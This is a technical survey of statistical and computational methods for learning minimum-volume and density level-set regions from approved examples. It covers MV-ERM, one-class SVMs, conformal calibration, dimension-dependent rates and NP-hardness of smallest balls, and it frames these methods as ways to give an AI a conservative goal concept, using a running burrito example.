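There is a sharper argument for regions that contain every example. A region that leaves out a share ε of approvals contains all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−nε). Dividing the risk among the descriptions as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no L-bit region containing all the examples leaves out more than

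(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

of the approvals. To keep this to 0.1, one needs about 720 examples for 100 bits and about 100 for 10 bits. That is a large saving, but the region then has to stretch around every mistaken approval in the sample. It is also still hundreds of examples.

The shape of a usable goal learned from a handful of examples therefore depends mostly on the candidate class and on which regions have short descriptions. That may work well in practice. An AI that already knows a lot about food might have a short description for "ordinary edible burrito", and five examples could be enough to pick it out. But five examples can't show that the concept is a good one, so the evidence for that would have to come from whatever taught the AI about food.

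### A price on complexity

MV-ERM with one fixed φ treats a ball and a region made of a thousand fragments alike, provided both are in the class. Scott and Nowak's second procedure, MV-SRM, charges for the difference. It chooses the region that minimises

μ(G) + 2φ(G), subject to P̂(G) ≥ α − φ(G).

Since φ grows with the length of the description, this is a formal version of "simple and narrow". It resembles Turner's loss function, which has one term for volume and another for complexity, but here the number of examples largely determines the weight on complexity.

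Suppose a simple region with a 40-bit description covers 20% of outcome space, an elaborate region with a 400-bit description covers 15%, and both pass the test. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, their totals are 0.28 and 0.39, so the procedure picks the simple region. With a million examples, the totals are 0.21 and 0.17, so it picks the elaborate one. The choice switches at about 100,000 examples. On this account, a learner should prefer simple concepts because it has little evidence, and the preference should fade as evidence accumulates.

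This partly answers the worry that the choice between narrowness and simplicity is arbitrary, but two choices remain. One is which regions get short descriptions. The other is the units of μ, which affect the total because it adds a volume to a probability. The units did not matter with the quota alone.

Scott and Nowak prove that MV-SRM balances the two terms nearly as well as someone who knew P could. Let E(G) be the excess volume of G plus its missing mass, counting either as zero if it is negative. Suppose that P has a density relative to μ, and that for every mass level some minimum volume set has exactly that probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

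E(Ĝ) ≤ (1 + 1/γ_α) · min [μ(G) − μ(G*) + 2φ(G)],

where the minimum is over candidate regions with a true probability of at least α, G* is the minimum volume set, and γ_α is the density at its edge. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality. The numbers it gives can be weak. If μ measures regions as a share of the whole space, 1/γ_α can be as large as 1/(1 − α), which makes the factor in front 11 when α is 0.9. With 10,000 examples and a 100-bit region, the right-hand side could then exceed 1.3 even if that region were perfect.

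They also show that if the candidate class for MV-ERM grows with the sample, but slowly enough, then excess volume and missing mass both tend to zero with probability 1, for every distribution P. A grid works if its number of cells grows more slowly than n. No fixed class has this property, called universal consistency, because a small class lacks the right region for some distributions, and φ does not shrink for a class rich enough to approximate every region. Universal consistency does not establish how many examples are enough, which depends heavily on the dimension. The region it guarantees in the limit is also defined by P, so if inspectors keep approving the same faulty burrito, a consistent procedure will learn to include it.

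Scott and Nowak's experiments suggest how far practice departs from these bounds. They estimated regions made of square cells for a distribution with two peaks. The penalty with the best theoretical guarantee was so large that they had to multiply it by 0.01 to get meaningful results. With a different penalty, the estimated region included specks, tiny isolated squares that each contained a single point. They removed these by making the penalty also depend on the volume of each square. With that change and a majority vote over many shifted grids, the region they estimated from 10,000 points was almost identical to the true one.

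### Drawing the region in practice

Searching through every candidate region is often too slow. The most direct alternative is to estimate the density and keep the outcomes where it is high. A kernel density estimate, for instance, places a small bump on each example and adds the bumps together. One then sets a threshold so that the required share of examples lies above it. Estimating the whole density is harder than necessary, because only the density near the threshold matters. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott tested this method on five data sets. It did fairly well on the one with two features but was not competitive on the others, which had between 5 and 20.

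The one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 2001, looks for the boundary directly. It converts each example xᵢ into a long list of features Φ(xᵢ) and gives it a score, ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩, which is a weighted sum of those features. It then chooses the weights w and a threshold b to

minimise ½‖w‖² − κb + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The region consists of all outcomes that score above the threshold b. ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of b, and κ is an upper limit on the share of examples outside the region.

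Volume does not appear in this problem. With the usual choice of features, the score is again a sum of bumps on some of the examples, and the user has to set their width. Very narrow bumps bring back the specks, and very wide ones merge into a single blob. Davenport and colleagues explain that many settings give a region with the right share of the examples, so the user has to find the setting with the smallest region. They estimated each region's volume by scattering random points over the space and counting how many fell inside.

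One can also use such random points for training. Label the approved examples "yes", draw a second set of points from μ, label them "no", and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart. People had done this for years as a rule of thumb. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that it solves the right problem if one weights the errors correctly. For a threshold λ, the classifier should minimise

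R(G) = (1 − P(G)) / (1 + λ) + λ · μ(G) / (1 + λ).

The classifier's error R(G) is a weighted sum of the share of approved outcomes that it rejects, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and the share of random points that it accepts, with weight λ/(1 + λ). Rearranging gives the excess mass, P(G) − λμ(G) = 1 − (1 + λ)R(G). Minimizing R(G) therefore maximizes the excess mass, so the best classifier accepts the density level set at λ.

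One can estimate R(G) from fresh examples and fresh random points, and so compare methods without any unacceptable outcomes. Steinwart and colleagues did this with 11,664 hourly records of one computer's network traffic, each with 12 features. A support vector machine trained to separate the records from random points did much better than the one-class version at nearly every threshold, though a mixture of Gaussians did as well as the first machine. They warned that the comparison might be unfair to the one-class machine, which does not use μ.

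Davenport and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fixed a quota of 0.9 instead of a threshold. On the data with two features, the one-class regions held 81% of new typical cases on average and varied widely, while those trained against random points held about 90% and varied little. On heart disease data with 13 features, both kinds of region held 88% of new typical cases, but the one-class region covered 28% of the space and the other covered 14%. On the data with 20 features, the best versions of the two methods performed about equally well.

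### Adding rejected examples

Points drawn from μ are artificial stand-ins for unacceptable outcomes. To compare them with real examples, Davenport and colleagues trained one classifier on typical cases and artificial points, and another on typical cases and real cases from a second class, which they treated as anomalies. The table shows how many new anomalies each classifier accepted.

| Data set | Features | Accepted after training on artificial points | Accepted after training on real anomalies |
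|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (synthetic) | 2 | 19% | 12% |
| Thyroid | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 77% | 69% |
| Heart | 13 | 61% | 23% |
| Ringnorm (synthetic) | 20 | 1% | 1% |

Using real anomalies helped a great deal on the heart data, but it also raised the share of typical cases rejected from 8% to 11%. It made little or no difference in three of the five data sets. Davenport and colleagues took this as a sign that evenly spread artificial points are often a reasonable guess.

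The heart result also shows that a smaller region can accept more anomalies. For this comparison they drew the artificial points close to the examples, because points scattered evenly over a space with many dimensions mostly land too far away to be useful. The resulting region covered only 0.2% of the space but accepted 61% of the anomalies. When they scattered the points evenly instead, the region was seventy times as large, covering 14% of the space, but accepted 41% of the anomalies.

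The experiment's setup favors training on real anomalies, because the new anomalies came from the same source as the old ones. In real use, Yudkowsky's objection to negative examples still applies, because new dangers may not resemble the rejected ones. Steinwart and colleagues' framework allows real rejections to be combined with artificial points, because μ can be any distribution from which one can draw points. For example, half of the "no" points could come from people's actual rejections and half from a uniform distribution over the whole space. Suppose the uniform distribution has density 1 everywhere, and rejections have density 9 in one area and 0 elsewhere. The combined density is then 5 in that area and 0.5 outside it, so outcomes in that area need ten times as many approvals to be included. Volume is still penalized everywhere else, including in directions where nobody has rejected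 anything.

The choice of the reference measure μ determines which regions count as small. Steinwart and colleagues point out that if the real aim is to tell acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, μ is a guess about where the unacceptable ones are. A classifier can be nearly perfect when judged against that guess and still do badly on the real task.

### Guaranteeing the share

None of these practical methods guarantees that a region will contain the required share of new approvals, but split conformal calibration can add that guarantee to any of them. It sets aside m of the approved examples and uses the rest to build a score that is low for typical outcomes and high for strange ones. It then scores the m examples and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score whose position in this list is α(m + 1), rounded up to a whole number, and the region consists of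 every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the next approved outcome comes from the same process as the m examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. The chance that it falls within the region is therefore at least α. Ohn notes that if no scores are tied, the chance is also at most α + 1/(m + 1). This argument holds for any P and any sample size. The method needs so little data because it uses the examples only to choose a threshold on a score that someone else has already fixed.

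When α = 0.9 and nine examples are set aside, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the standard procedure accepts every possible outcome. This satisfies the guarantee, but it is the opposite of what a conservative concept should do. Scott and Nowak's procedure produces a region that shrinks to almost nothing when there are too few examples.

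The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible samples. Each calibration sample produces a region with a fixed true share of approvals, and *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) recalls that this share follows a beta distribution across samples. With nine examples and α = 0.9, this means a 13% chance that the region holds less than 80% of approvals. The standard deviation of the share is about 9 percentage points with nine examples, 3 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 examples, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found that even with 100 examples the share varied too much for the average to be a good guide to any single region.

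The procedure does nothing to keep the region small. The set of all outcomes always meets the requirement, as *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) observes. So does a region calibrated with a useless score. If one scores burritos by a random number printed on the wrapper, the calibrated region will hold 90% of good burritos and 90% of poisoned ones. For the two sizes of burrito, given enough calibration examples, a score based on the distance from 400 grams and a score based on an accurate density both produce regions that hold 90% of approvals, but the first region is the single interval that includes the gap and the second is the two separate pieces.

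Recent work tries to guarantee both the share and the size. In *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) first proved that a method that makes no assumptions about P cannot come close to the size of the smallest region of any shape, except in a trivial way. They then considered only unions of k intervals, a class with finite VC dimension, and gave an efficient method that comes close to the smallest such union for every P. In their paper on high-dimensional sets, Gao and colleagues extended the idea to balls. The share is again guaranteed at any sample size, but the volume guarantee requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the dimension, and it compares the region with the smallest ball holding slightly more than the quota. As in Scott and Nowak's theorem, these volume guarantees are relative to a restricted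 class of candidate regions.

Other methods build knowledge or guesses about P into the score. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, train a model to draw the smallest-volume balls around its predictions, with shapes that depend on how distance is measured, and then calibrate the result. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) looks for the method with the smallest expected region under an assumed distribution, among all methods that would still capture the promised share if the assumption were false, so a wrong assumption only makes the region larger than necessary.

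Ohn bounds the volume wasted by using a poor score when the score comes from a density estimate. The estimate ranks outcomes from most to least typical, and calibration only sets the cutoff. Volume is wasted only if the estimate ranks some outcome outside the true region above one inside it. Under Ohn's smoothness conditions, if the estimate's largest error anywhere is r, the wasted volume is at most of order r², apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases, so halving the error cuts this bound to about a quarter. An estimate that is accurate only on average does not have the same guarantee, because its errors may be concentrated at the region's boundary.

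## How the amount of data needed grows with dimension

Scott and Nowak's sample sizes depend on a candidate class chosen in advance, such as balls or trees. Often nobody knows what shape the approved outcomes form, so one can assume only that their density is fairly smooth. The best possible method then learns the region at a rate that depends most of all on d, the number of features that describe each outcome.

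### Smoothness and the margin exponent

If two features describe an outcome, we can picture its density as the height of a landscape. The threshold λ is a water level, and the density level set is the land above the water.

The smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the density can change. With β = 1, no slope is steeper than some fixed number L, so two outcomes at distance r differ in density by at most L·r. With β = 2, the slope has to change gradually, so the tangent plane at any point is off by at most L·r² at distance r. In general, a polynomial of degree less than β fits the density around each point with an error of at most L·r^β at distance r.

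The margin exponent, γ, describes the beach. If the tide moves the water level up or down by ε, the beach consists of all the land it covers or uncovers. A density has margin exponent γ at λ if, for some constant c and every small ε,

μ{x : 0 < |f(x) − λ| < ε} ≤ c · ε^γ.

If the land rises from the water at a steady slope, a tide half as high covers half as much beach, and γ = 1. If the land is nearly level at the waterline, the beach is wide and narrows slowly as the tide gets smaller. With γ = 1/2, for example, a tide a quarter as high still covers half as much beach.

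The density of the normal distribution N(0,1) slopes steadily at the edge of the region. For a quota of 0.9, the threshold is a density of 0.103. Outcomes whose density is within 0.01 of the threshold cover a total length of 0.24, and those within 0.001 cover 0.024, so γ = 1. A density with β of 1 or more can't have a larger γ, because it has no sudden jumps. Rigollet and Vert show that γ · min(β, 1) can exceed 1 only if the region or its complement has no interior.

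### How fast the error shrinks

Rigollet and Vert analysed the region where a kernel density estimate exceeds the threshold. Let h be the width of the estimate's bumps. Averaging over a distance h blurs the density by about h^β. A neighbourhood of that width holds roughly n·h^d examples, so chance moves the estimate by about 1/√(n·h^d). Wide bumps make the blur worse and narrow ones make the noise worse. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and each is then

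r = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

An estimate with an error of r puts an outcome on the wrong side of the threshold only if its true density is within r of λ. By the margin condition, such outcomes have a total volume of order r^γ at most. Each unit of that volume lowers the excess mass by at most r, so the total loss is of order r^(1+γ). This is roughly how Rigollet and Vert reach their two rates, which hold when γ · min(β, 1) ≤ 1:

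- excess mass lost: n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d))
- volume of disagreement: (n/log n)^(−γβ/(2β+d))

The volume of disagreement is the total size of the outcomes that belong to one region but not the other. Its rate includes a logarithm because the density may be flat at exactly λ. An estimate that is slightly too high would then include the whole flat stretch. To prevent this, Rigollet and Vert keep only outcomes whose estimated density exceeds λ by a small offset, of order r·√(log n). The offset also leaves out borderline outcomes, which is useful to someone who wants a conservative concept.

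In the standard case of β = γ = 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the volume of disagreement shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples.

| Features | Data needed to halve the excess mass lost | Data needed to halve the volume of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 10 | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 times | 5 × 10^30 times |

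If someone has 1,000 approved burritos and wants to halve the volume of disagreement, a total of 16,000 is enough when the only features are weight and salt. With ten features, it takes about 4 million burritos, and with a hundred, it takes a 34-digit number of them. But if the candidate sets come from a fixed class of limited variety, the missing mass shrinks at roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times the data halves it in any dimension.

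A rate describes how the error changes as data accumulate, not how large it is to begin with. The rate is also for the worst density that meets the assumptions, so a particular P may be much easier to learn.

### Bumps that no method can detect

Rigollet and Vert showed that, when γβ ≤ 1, no method achieves a faster rate than kernels for every density that meets the assumptions. They proved this by constructing many densities that produce nearly identical samples but have different level sets.

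We start with a density equal to 1 everywhere on a cube with sides of length 1, and set the threshold to 1 as well, so every outcome is exactly at the threshold. We then place small balls of radius κ on a grid and pair up some of them. In each pair, we raise the density in one ball by a bump of height about κ^β and lower it by the same amount in the other, which keeps the total probability at 1. The smoothness assumption rules out much higher bumps. The raised balls belong to the level set and the lowered ones do not, so learning the region means learning which ball in each pair was raised.

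A ball contains about n·κ^d examples, and its bump changes that number by about n·κ^(d+β). Chance changes it by about the square root of n·κ^d. The bump can't be reliably distinguished from chance variation when κ is at most about n^(−1/(2β+d)), and this threshold is also the best kernel width. Any method then gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong. The margin condition allows about κ^(γβ−d) such balls, with a total volume of order κ^(γβ). Substituting the threshold for κ gives the rate for the volume of disagreement without its logarithmic factor. To get that factor, Rigollet and Vert use a second family of densities, in which a method must also find which balls contain a bump.

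For example, a grid over ten features with only three cells along each side has 3^10 = 59,049 cells, so a million examples would put an average of 17 in each cell. A hill that raised the density by a third throughout one cell would add fewer than six examples, while chance typically adds or removes about four. Even a hill a third as wide as the whole space is therefore hard to detect with a million examples.

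The bound applies to neural networks as well as kernels. If a network learns a tight region in a hundred dimensions from a realistic number of examples, P must have structure beyond smoothness that suits the network.

When the density has a steady slope at the edge (γ = 1), the condition γβ ≤ 1 excludes densities with β > 1, although the upper bounds hold for them too. Ohn recently proved a lower bound for γ = 1 and β ≥ 1, in a setting where the right region depends on circumstances. If d_X features describe the customer and d_Y features describe the burrito, the excess mass lost can shrink no faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d_X+d_Y)), up to logarithms. This is Rigollet and Vert's rate with the dimension equal to the total number of features.

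In this setting, the region's share of approvals is easier to get right than its shape. Ohn gives a method whose error in the share is of order (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d_X)) for the worst-served kind of customer. The exponent does not depend on the number of burrito features, and the rate holds even if the density estimate never becomes accurate. With β = 1, two customer features and ten burrito features, halving this error takes about 16 times as much data, while halving the error of the best density estimate takes about 16,000 times as much. A region could therefore hold 90% of approvals for every kind of customer and still have badly misplaced edges.

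### The worst place on the boundary

Suppose a learned region matches the true one except for an extra speck far away, with a millionth of the true region's volume. The volume of disagreement is tiny, but the Hausdorff distance is large, because it is the greatest distance from any point of either region to the nearest point of the other.

The speck hardly matters if a machine picks accepted outcomes at random, since it will land there about once in a million tries. But a machine that looks for the cheapest accepted burrito will choose it every time, even if it is in the speck. A bound on the Hausdorff distance limits how far that burrito can be from the true region, but the burrito may still be unsafe to eat, because there may be unacceptable outcomes within that distance.

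Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, study how fast this distance can shrink. Their assumption about the edge is that the density differs from the threshold by at least a constant times the distance to the edge, raised to some power a. A steady slope has a = 1, and flatter edges have larger values. The best possible rate is

(n/log n)^(−1/(d+2a)).

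For a steady slope, this is the same as the rate for the volume of disagreement with β = γ = 1, so halving the Hausdorff distance also takes 2^(d+2) times as much data. With a = 2, it takes 2^(d+4) times as much, or 16,384 times in ten dimensions. If the density drops abruptly at the edge, a = 0 and the factor is 2^d, which is still 1,024 in ten dimensions.

The method behind this result divides the space into equal cubes and keeps each cube in which the share of examples, divided by the cube's volume, reaches the threshold. The right cube size depends on a, which nobody knows in advance, so Singh and colleagues choose the size from the data. They try a range of sizes and measure the gap between the density and the threshold in the cube that best fits the edge. This gap shrinks as the cubes get smaller, so they add a penalty for small cubes and pick the size with the lowest sum of gap and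 penalty.

They also have to assume that the true region has no sharp spikes, extremely thin ribbons or arbitrarily small isolated pieces, because no finite sample could reveal them. A rare dish that people approve of only if the cook follows the recipe very precisely might form such an isolated piece.

The difference between average and worst-case error matters for density estimates too. The bound of order r² on wasted volume applies only if r is the estimate's largest error. If r is only the root-mean-square error near the threshold, Ohn proves a weaker bound of order r^(4/3) and shows that the exponent cannot be improved in general. For r = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 0.0001 and about 0.002. A low average error on test data is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate at the edges.

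### Finding the full support

The support of P is the set of all outcomes with positive density, apart from details at its boundary. Its edge is easier to find than the edge of a level set at a positive threshold. A bump on top of a density of 1 adds only a slight excess to an already large count, but a single example proves that there is a bump where the density would otherwise be 0. In the second case, about one example falls in a bump of width κ once n·κ^(β+d) reaches 1, so the smallest detectable width is n^(−1/(β+d)) instead of n^(−1/(2β+d)).

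Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, proved that the volume of disagreement for the support shrinks as n^(−γβ/(β+d)), up to logarithms, for β ≤ 2 and γβ ≤ 1, where γ describes how quickly the density rises from zero. Kernel bumps of the usual width do not achieve this rate, so they use narrower bumps where the density is low. With β = γ = 1, halving the error takes 2^(d+1) times the data, or 2,048 times in ten dimensions. A level set needs twice as much, and both requirements double with each added dimension. The rate for the Hausdorff distance improves similarly, to (n/log n)^(−1/(d+a)), according to Singh and colleagues.

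Estimating the support is the easier problem, but the support is mostly unsuitable as a conservative concept. It corresponds to α = 1, so it includes every kind of outcome that anyone might approve, even rarely or by mistake.

### What stronger assumptions buy

Assuming more smoothness weakens the effect of dimension. With γ = 1, halving the volume of disagreement takes 2^(2+d/β) times as much data, so the factor depends on the ratio of dimension to smoothness. Reducing it to 16 requires β = 5 in ten dimensions and β = 50 in a hundred. A β of 50 means that a polynomial of degree 49 closely fits the density around every point near the threshold. It is hard to see how anyone could check this assumption, and a single abrupt rule, such as an inspector rejecting every burrito above 700 grams, could make it false.

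Another option is to restrict how the edge can bend. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, assume that a ball of some fixed radius can roll along the whole boundary, both inside and outside the region, without getting stuck. They use a density estimate to find examples that are almost certainly inside the region, then wrap a surface made of arcs of balls around them. They estimate the radius of those balls from the data. Both the Hausdorff distance and the volume of disagreement are then at most of the order of the larger of

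(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) and (log n/n)^(2/(d+1)).

Greater smoothness improves only the first expression. In ten dimensions, the second is larger once β exceeds about 2.9, and halving the error then takes about 45 times as much data. In a hundred dimensions, it takes about 10^15 times as much. This limit may be specific to the method, because individual examples determine the surface and are sparse near the edge.

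Using a fixed candidate class slows this growth the most. Going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the number of examples that Gao and colleagues need to compete with the best ball by only 100. For a union of k balls, with k fixed, the number grows as k·d². The drawback is that the best ball may fit very loosely. Suppose approved outcomes are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. The smallest region that holds 90% of them has a volume of 0.9. The smallest ball that holds 90% of them is more than five times as large as that region in ten dimensions, and hundreds of millions of times as large in a hundred. Enough data would let one learn the ball accurately, but in a hundred dimensions nearly all of it would lie outside the cube.

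### Data near a low-dimensional surface

An outcome described by a hundred numbers may vary in only a few ways. If a burrito's size, filling and spiciness determine everything else about it, the example burritos lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the hundred-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Jiang (2017), in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN*, studied what this does to the rate. DBSCAN is a popular clustering method from 1996 that looks for examples with many close neighbours and links those that are near each other. Jiang proved that its clusters approach the separate pieces of the level set. If the data fill all D dimensions, the Hausdorff distance shrinks as n^(−1/(2a+D)), where a again measures how flat the density is at the edge. If they lie on a d-dimensional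 manifold, it shrinks as

n^(−1/(2a + d·max(1, a))),

ignoring logarithms in both cases. For the cook's burritos and a steady slope, halving the distance takes 2^5 = 32 times the data instead of 2^102 times.

The intrinsic dimension, d, can be estimated from the data. Around any example, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows roughly as the radius to the power d. If doubling the number of neighbours requires a 26% larger radius, the data are three-dimensional there, because 1.26³ is about 2. In a hundred dimensions, a 0.7% larger radius would be enough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports a result by Kim and colleagues (2019) that, for compact manifolds with bounded curvature, the best method's chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows.

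The error in the region itself shrinks much more slowly, and even Jiang's rate depends on strong conditions. The manifold must be smooth, with limited curvature and no boundary, and every example must lie exactly on it. The rate is the best possible when a ≤ 1, but Jiang left the question open for flatter edges. Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Moreno (2020), in *Level set and density estimation on manifolds*, allowed the manifold to have a boundary, as long as the level set does not touch it. They proved that a kernel method then finds the level set in the limit, in both Hausdorff distance and volume.

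More recent work has improved density estimation on manifolds, but this does not determine where a region's edges are. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025) constructs an estimate whose error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, and the only dimension in the rate's exponent is the intrinsic one. The rate is as fast as n^(−1/2) for some error measures, which compare the averages of smooth functions under the true and estimated distributions. A region corresponds to a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the region's edge. Because this function is not smooth, the guarantee does not directly apply to it.

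A three-dimensional surface has no volume in a hundred-dimensional space, so every region on it counts as equally small. Jiang avoids this problem by measuring density along the surface itself. But an AI cannot make a burrito that lies exactly on the surface, so its goal has to allow small departures in the other 97 directions. Examples that lie exactly on the surface do not show how large a departure to allow in each direction. If every example has the same water content and no ricin, the data do not show that an extra gram of water is harmless and a gram of ricin is deadly.

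## Finding the smallest region by computer

A computer may be unable to find a good region even when there are enough examples to identify one. Scott and Nowak's procedure picks the smallest candidate region that holds enough of the examples, but does not specify how to search for it.

With one feature the search is easy. Suppose people have approved 1,000 burritos, we know only their weights, and the region must be an interval that holds 900 of them. We sort the weights and pick the shortest of the 101 intervals that run from one weight to the weight 899 places later. With ten features and balls instead of intervals, we can't sort the examples this way. The smallest ball around a group of points in ten dimensions is determined by at most eleven points on its surface, so we could try every set of eleven examples. But there are about 2 × 10^25 such sets, and the number grows roughly as n^(d+1)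 for n examples with d features.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n²·d. Trying every set of d + 1 examples is not efficient in this sense because d is in the exponent of the running time.

### All of the examples or most of them

A computer can efficiently find the smallest ball that contains all the examples. For any given centre, the smallest possible radius is the distance to the farthest example. This distance is a convex function of the centre, which means that any local minimum is also the global minimum. A computer can therefore keep moving the centre to reduce the distance without getting stuck in a worse local minimum.

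However, a single mistaken approval can make the region far too large. If 999 burritos fill a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions and one item approved by mistake lies 20 away from its centre, the smallest ball containing all 1,000 has a radius of 10.5 and about 16 billion times the volume.

If the ball has to hold only 900 of the examples, its radius is the distance from the centre to the 900th-nearest one. Different centres leave out different examples, so this radius can have many local minima, and a search that moves the centre only when the radius shrinks may stop at one that isn't the smallest. Shenmaier proved in 2015 that finding the smallest such ball is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

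The proof, which Gao and colleagues adapt in their paper on high-dimensional sets, starts from the problem of deciding whether a network where everyone has exactly Δ friends contains k people who are all friends with one another. Each person becomes a point with one coordinate per friendship, equal to 1 if the person belongs to that friendship and 0 otherwise. The squared distance between two people is then 2Δ − 2 if they are friends and 2Δ if they are not. The smallest ball containing k mutual friends therefore has a squared radius of (Δ − 1)(1 − 1/k), while for any other group of k people the squared radius is at least 2/k² larger. With Δ = 10 and k = 5, the radius is 2.683 for mutual friends and at least 2.698 for any other group.

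An algorithm that always found the smallest ball around k points could therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard when k is a fixed share of the network. An approximate algorithm could also solve it if its error were smaller than the difference between the radii, which is only half a percent here and less in larger networks. Adding features that are 0 for everyone raises d without changing any distance, and with enough of them 1/d^ε becomes small compared with that difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that, for any constant ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can always find a ball whose radius is within a factor of 1 + 1/d^ε of the smallest, unless P = NP.

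This result concerns the worst possible set of examples. Examples of real burritos presumably don't encode a hard puzzle about friendships, so a method could work well on them. But the limit applies to a very capable AI as much as to an ordinary program.

### Competing with the best ball

Gao and colleagues look for a region that is nearly as small as the best ball but need not be a ball itself. A region S is Γ-competitive if it holds a share α of the approvals and

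vol(S)^(1/d) ≤ Γ · vol(B)^(1/d),

where B is the smallest ball that holds slightly more than α. The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so taking the d-th root turns volumes back into something like radii.

A simple algorithm achieves Γ = 2. For every pair of examples, it draws a ball centred on each one that just reaches the other, then keeps the smallest ball that holds enough examples. In the optimal ball, the smallest possible one that holds enough examples, the two most distant examples are at most two radii apart. The candidate ball centred on one of them and reaching the other therefore contains every example in the optimal ball and has at most twice its radius.

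For more than twenty years, the best method used coresets. Bădoiu, Har-Peled and Indyk showed in 2002 that any set of points contains a coreset of about 1/ε points whose smallest enclosing ball matches that of the whole set with an error of about ε in the radius. Twenty points are enough for an error of about 5%, however many features there are. If the ball needs to hold only a share of the examples, the algorithm has to search for the coreset, and the search gets slower as ε shrinks. This approach reaches a Γ of about 1 + 1/log d in polynomial time.

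Gao and colleagues' algorithm reaches Γ = 1 + O(d^(−1/2+o(1))), where o(1) is a term that vanishes as d grows. It outputs an ellipsoid, which is a ball stretched or squashed along perpendicular directions. The steps below include numbers for 100 features.

1. Draw a coarse ball for every pair of examples, as above, and discard those that hold too few.
2. In each coarse ball, measure the variance of the examples along each of d perpendicular directions. If the ball's radius is R, call a direction wide when the variance along it is at least R²/√d. The variances add up to at most R², so at most √d directions are wide, or ten out of a hundred.
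3. Shrink the space along the wide directions by a factor of √d, which is also ten here.
4. Take the average of the shrunken examples as a centre, and draw the smallest ball around it that holds the required share.
5. Undo the shrinking, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid.
6. Keep the smallest of the ellipsoids from all the coarse balls.

The algorithm uses the average instead of the ball's true centre because a few examples at the edge can determine the true centre, so outliers can easily move it. If the average is far from the true centre, most of the examples must be on the average's side, and therefore closer to it. This argument works only if the variance is small in every direction, which step 3 ensures.

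Steps 4 and 5 both make the region larger. Undoing the shrinking can stretch ten directions by a factor of ten each, which multiplies the volume by up to 10^10. The error in the centre also makes the ball in step 4 too large. An earlier version of the theorem added this error directly to the radius, which gave Γ = 1 + O(d^(−1/3+o(1))) and a volume factor of exp(O(d^(2/3+o(1)))). A more careful argument adds the squares of the error and the radius instead, as in Pythagoras's theorem, which reduces the volume factor to exp(O(d^(1/2+o(1)))).

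It is much easier to output a ball if the examples inside the best ball vary about equally in every direction. In that case, Gao and colleagues find a ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the smallest, however many features there are. In the cases that are hard to compute, those examples lie close to a lower-dimensional flat surface, although Jiang found that low-dimensional structure can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

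One ball is a poor fit for burritos that come in two sizes. To find a region comparable in volume to the best union of k balls, the algorithm repeatedly adds the ellipsoid that holds the most uncovered examples per unit of volume. With k = 2 and a slack of 0.05 in the share of examples covered, the result may consist of dozens of ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid must hold at least about 0.3% of the examples, or about 30 out of 10,000, so none can surround just a single burrito.

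### Close in radius, far in volume

Volume scales with the radius raised to the power d, so a small error in the radius becomes a large error in volume. The table shows how many times larger than the best ball a region could be, with all hidden constants set to 1.

| Features | Coarse balls (Γ = 2) | Coresets (Γ = 1 + 1/ln d) | Ellipsoids (Γ = 1 + 1/√d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 37 | 16 |
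| 100 | 10^30 | 3 × 10^8 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^301 | 5 × 10^58 | 3 × 10^13 |

With 100 features, a ball with the same centre as the best ball and a 10% larger radius has about 14,000 times the volume. If an AI's goal concept were the larger ball, only about one in 14,000 of the outcomes it could choose would lie inside the best ball.

Every outcome in a slightly larger ball is still close to the best one. An ellipsoid can reach much further, because its "radius" here is a geometric average over all directions. Stretching ten of a hundred directions tenfold raises that average by only 26%, but puts some outcomes at ten times the original radius from the centre. The algorithm makes this less arbitrary by stretching only directions in which the examples vary a lot, but those examples can include mistaken approvals.

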